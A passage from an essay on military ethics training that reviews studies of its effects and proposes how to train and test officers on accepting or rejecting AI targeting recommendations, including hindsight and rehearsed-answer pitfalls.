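The study had no untrained comparison group, so something other than the training may have caused the improvement. Warner and colleagues answer that time alone should not have improved behaviour, because among soldiers surveyed across Iraq in 2007, those who had been there longer reported worse behaviour. But a lull in the fighting could have improved it, since combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct in the study. The questions about combat seem to cover the whole deployment, and the second sample had been in Iraq about seven months longer. Yet almost the same share had come under attack, 50% before the training and 51% after, which may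 mean the later months were calmer. Soldiers whose commanders had condemned misconduct may also have been less willing to admit to it, although the survey was anonymous and came about three months after the training.

Only 36 of the 421 soldiers in the second sample were officers or warrant officers, and the survey covered face-to-face encounters with civilians. The change was unclear on the item closest to a brigadier's decision, the rules of engagement. Even so, this is the only study to have measured how ethics training affects the behaviour of deployed personnel, according to Messervey, Peach and colleagues (2022) in *Training for Heat-of-the-Moment Thinking*.

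Other results are mixed. In a 2020 study by Agarwal, Williams and Miller, a semester at the US National Defense University did not change how 132 senior military and civilian students reasoned about moral questions. Siedlik and colleagues followed 55 newly enlisted Marines through six weeks of training that combined martial arts with ethical discussions, and found that their answers became less ethical. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the programme or some other part of the recruits' lives caused the change.

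At least one newer study improves on earlier designs by assigning people at random. Garcia (2024), in *Army cadets develop moral competency skills in coaching*, describes a field trial at West Point in which mentors discussed the moral side of ordinary tactical choices with cadets for 25 minutes at a time. The researchers randomly assigned 42 mentors and their platoons to the coaching and 14 to a comparison group, and the mentors held 386 sessions. Coached cadets reported significantly more moral humility and a stronger wish to improve traits such as courage and honesty. Garcia doesn't give the size of these differences in the article, which the Army published. Cadets who have just discussed humility with a mentor may also describe themselves as humbler without deciding anything differently. Windmueller (2025), in *Army ROTC instructors complete Moral Terrain Coaching course*, reports that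 the Army has since extended the method, training eight instructors of reserve officer cadets for a trial at a summer camp in 2025.

van Baarle and van Baarle (2025), in *Advancing ethics support in military organizations*, evaluated a tool that helps Dutch military employees reflect on their own and others' values. They drew on notes from 755 participants and 45 meetings with trainers, and call the tool promising. Notes like these can show how people experienced a discussion, but they don't record later decisions.

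None of these studies measured decisions made with AI advice, and no other study of ethics training appears to have done so. The West Point aircraft experiment measured such decisions but did not test training. Researchers could combine the two designs by randomly assigning officers to a session like the brigadier's or to an ordinary lesson, then giving everyone a mix of right and wrong AI recommendations a few weeks later. They would have to count both the wrong recommendations that officers followed and the right ones that they rejected. If untrained officers followed wrong recommendations 20% of the time and the session halved that, a study that gave each officer one wrong recommendation would need about 200 officers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

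### Tidy cases, hindsight and rehearsed answers

A written case is simpler than the situation it represents because its writer has chosen which facts matter and left out the rest. Officers also know from the title on the timetable to look for a moral problem. In a headquarters, the same recommendation might arrive among forty others, while staff are also dealing with a fuel shortage and a missing patrol. An instructor can make the case more realistic by placing the brigadier's building in an ordinary planning exercise and mentioning ethics only afterwards. West Point's coaches do something similar when they discuss moral questions during tactical training.

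Officers discussing a case in a calm classroom also don't feel the anger and fear that a real decision can provoke. Messervey and colleagues argue that people under stress rely more on automatic responses than on careful reasoning, while most military ethics training develops careful reasoning. They suggest adding realistic exercises in which personnel practise naming their emotions, setting goals in advance and taking other people's point of view. They present these as proposals for researchers to test. The techniques resemble the remedies in the American guidance on stress described earlier.

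Hindsight makes it hard to judge real cases fairly. Anyone who now studies the strike on the school in Minab knows that an internet search would have revealed the school, and will find it hard to imagine not searching. The reviewers had a list of targets and no reason to single out that one. A fairer exercise would give officers twenty entries from an invented target list, one of them out of date, and an hour to check as many as they could. Instructors can also test themselves for hindsight by having two groups of instructors mark the same decision, one told that the building held rockets and the other that it was a workshop. If the marks differ, the instructors are grading how the decision turned out instead of how well it was made.

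Officers also learn what instructors want to hear. After two or three sessions on the brigadier's case, everyone will send the drone. That is usually the right answer, so instructors can easily miss the habit, but it could fail badly when the only drone is protecting a patrol or a launch is ten minutes away. Instructors therefore need several versions of the case, including some in which the system has an excellent record and its advice is correct. If the system is wrong in every case officers see, they will learn to reject its advice, and in a real headquarters they may fail to strike real rockets.
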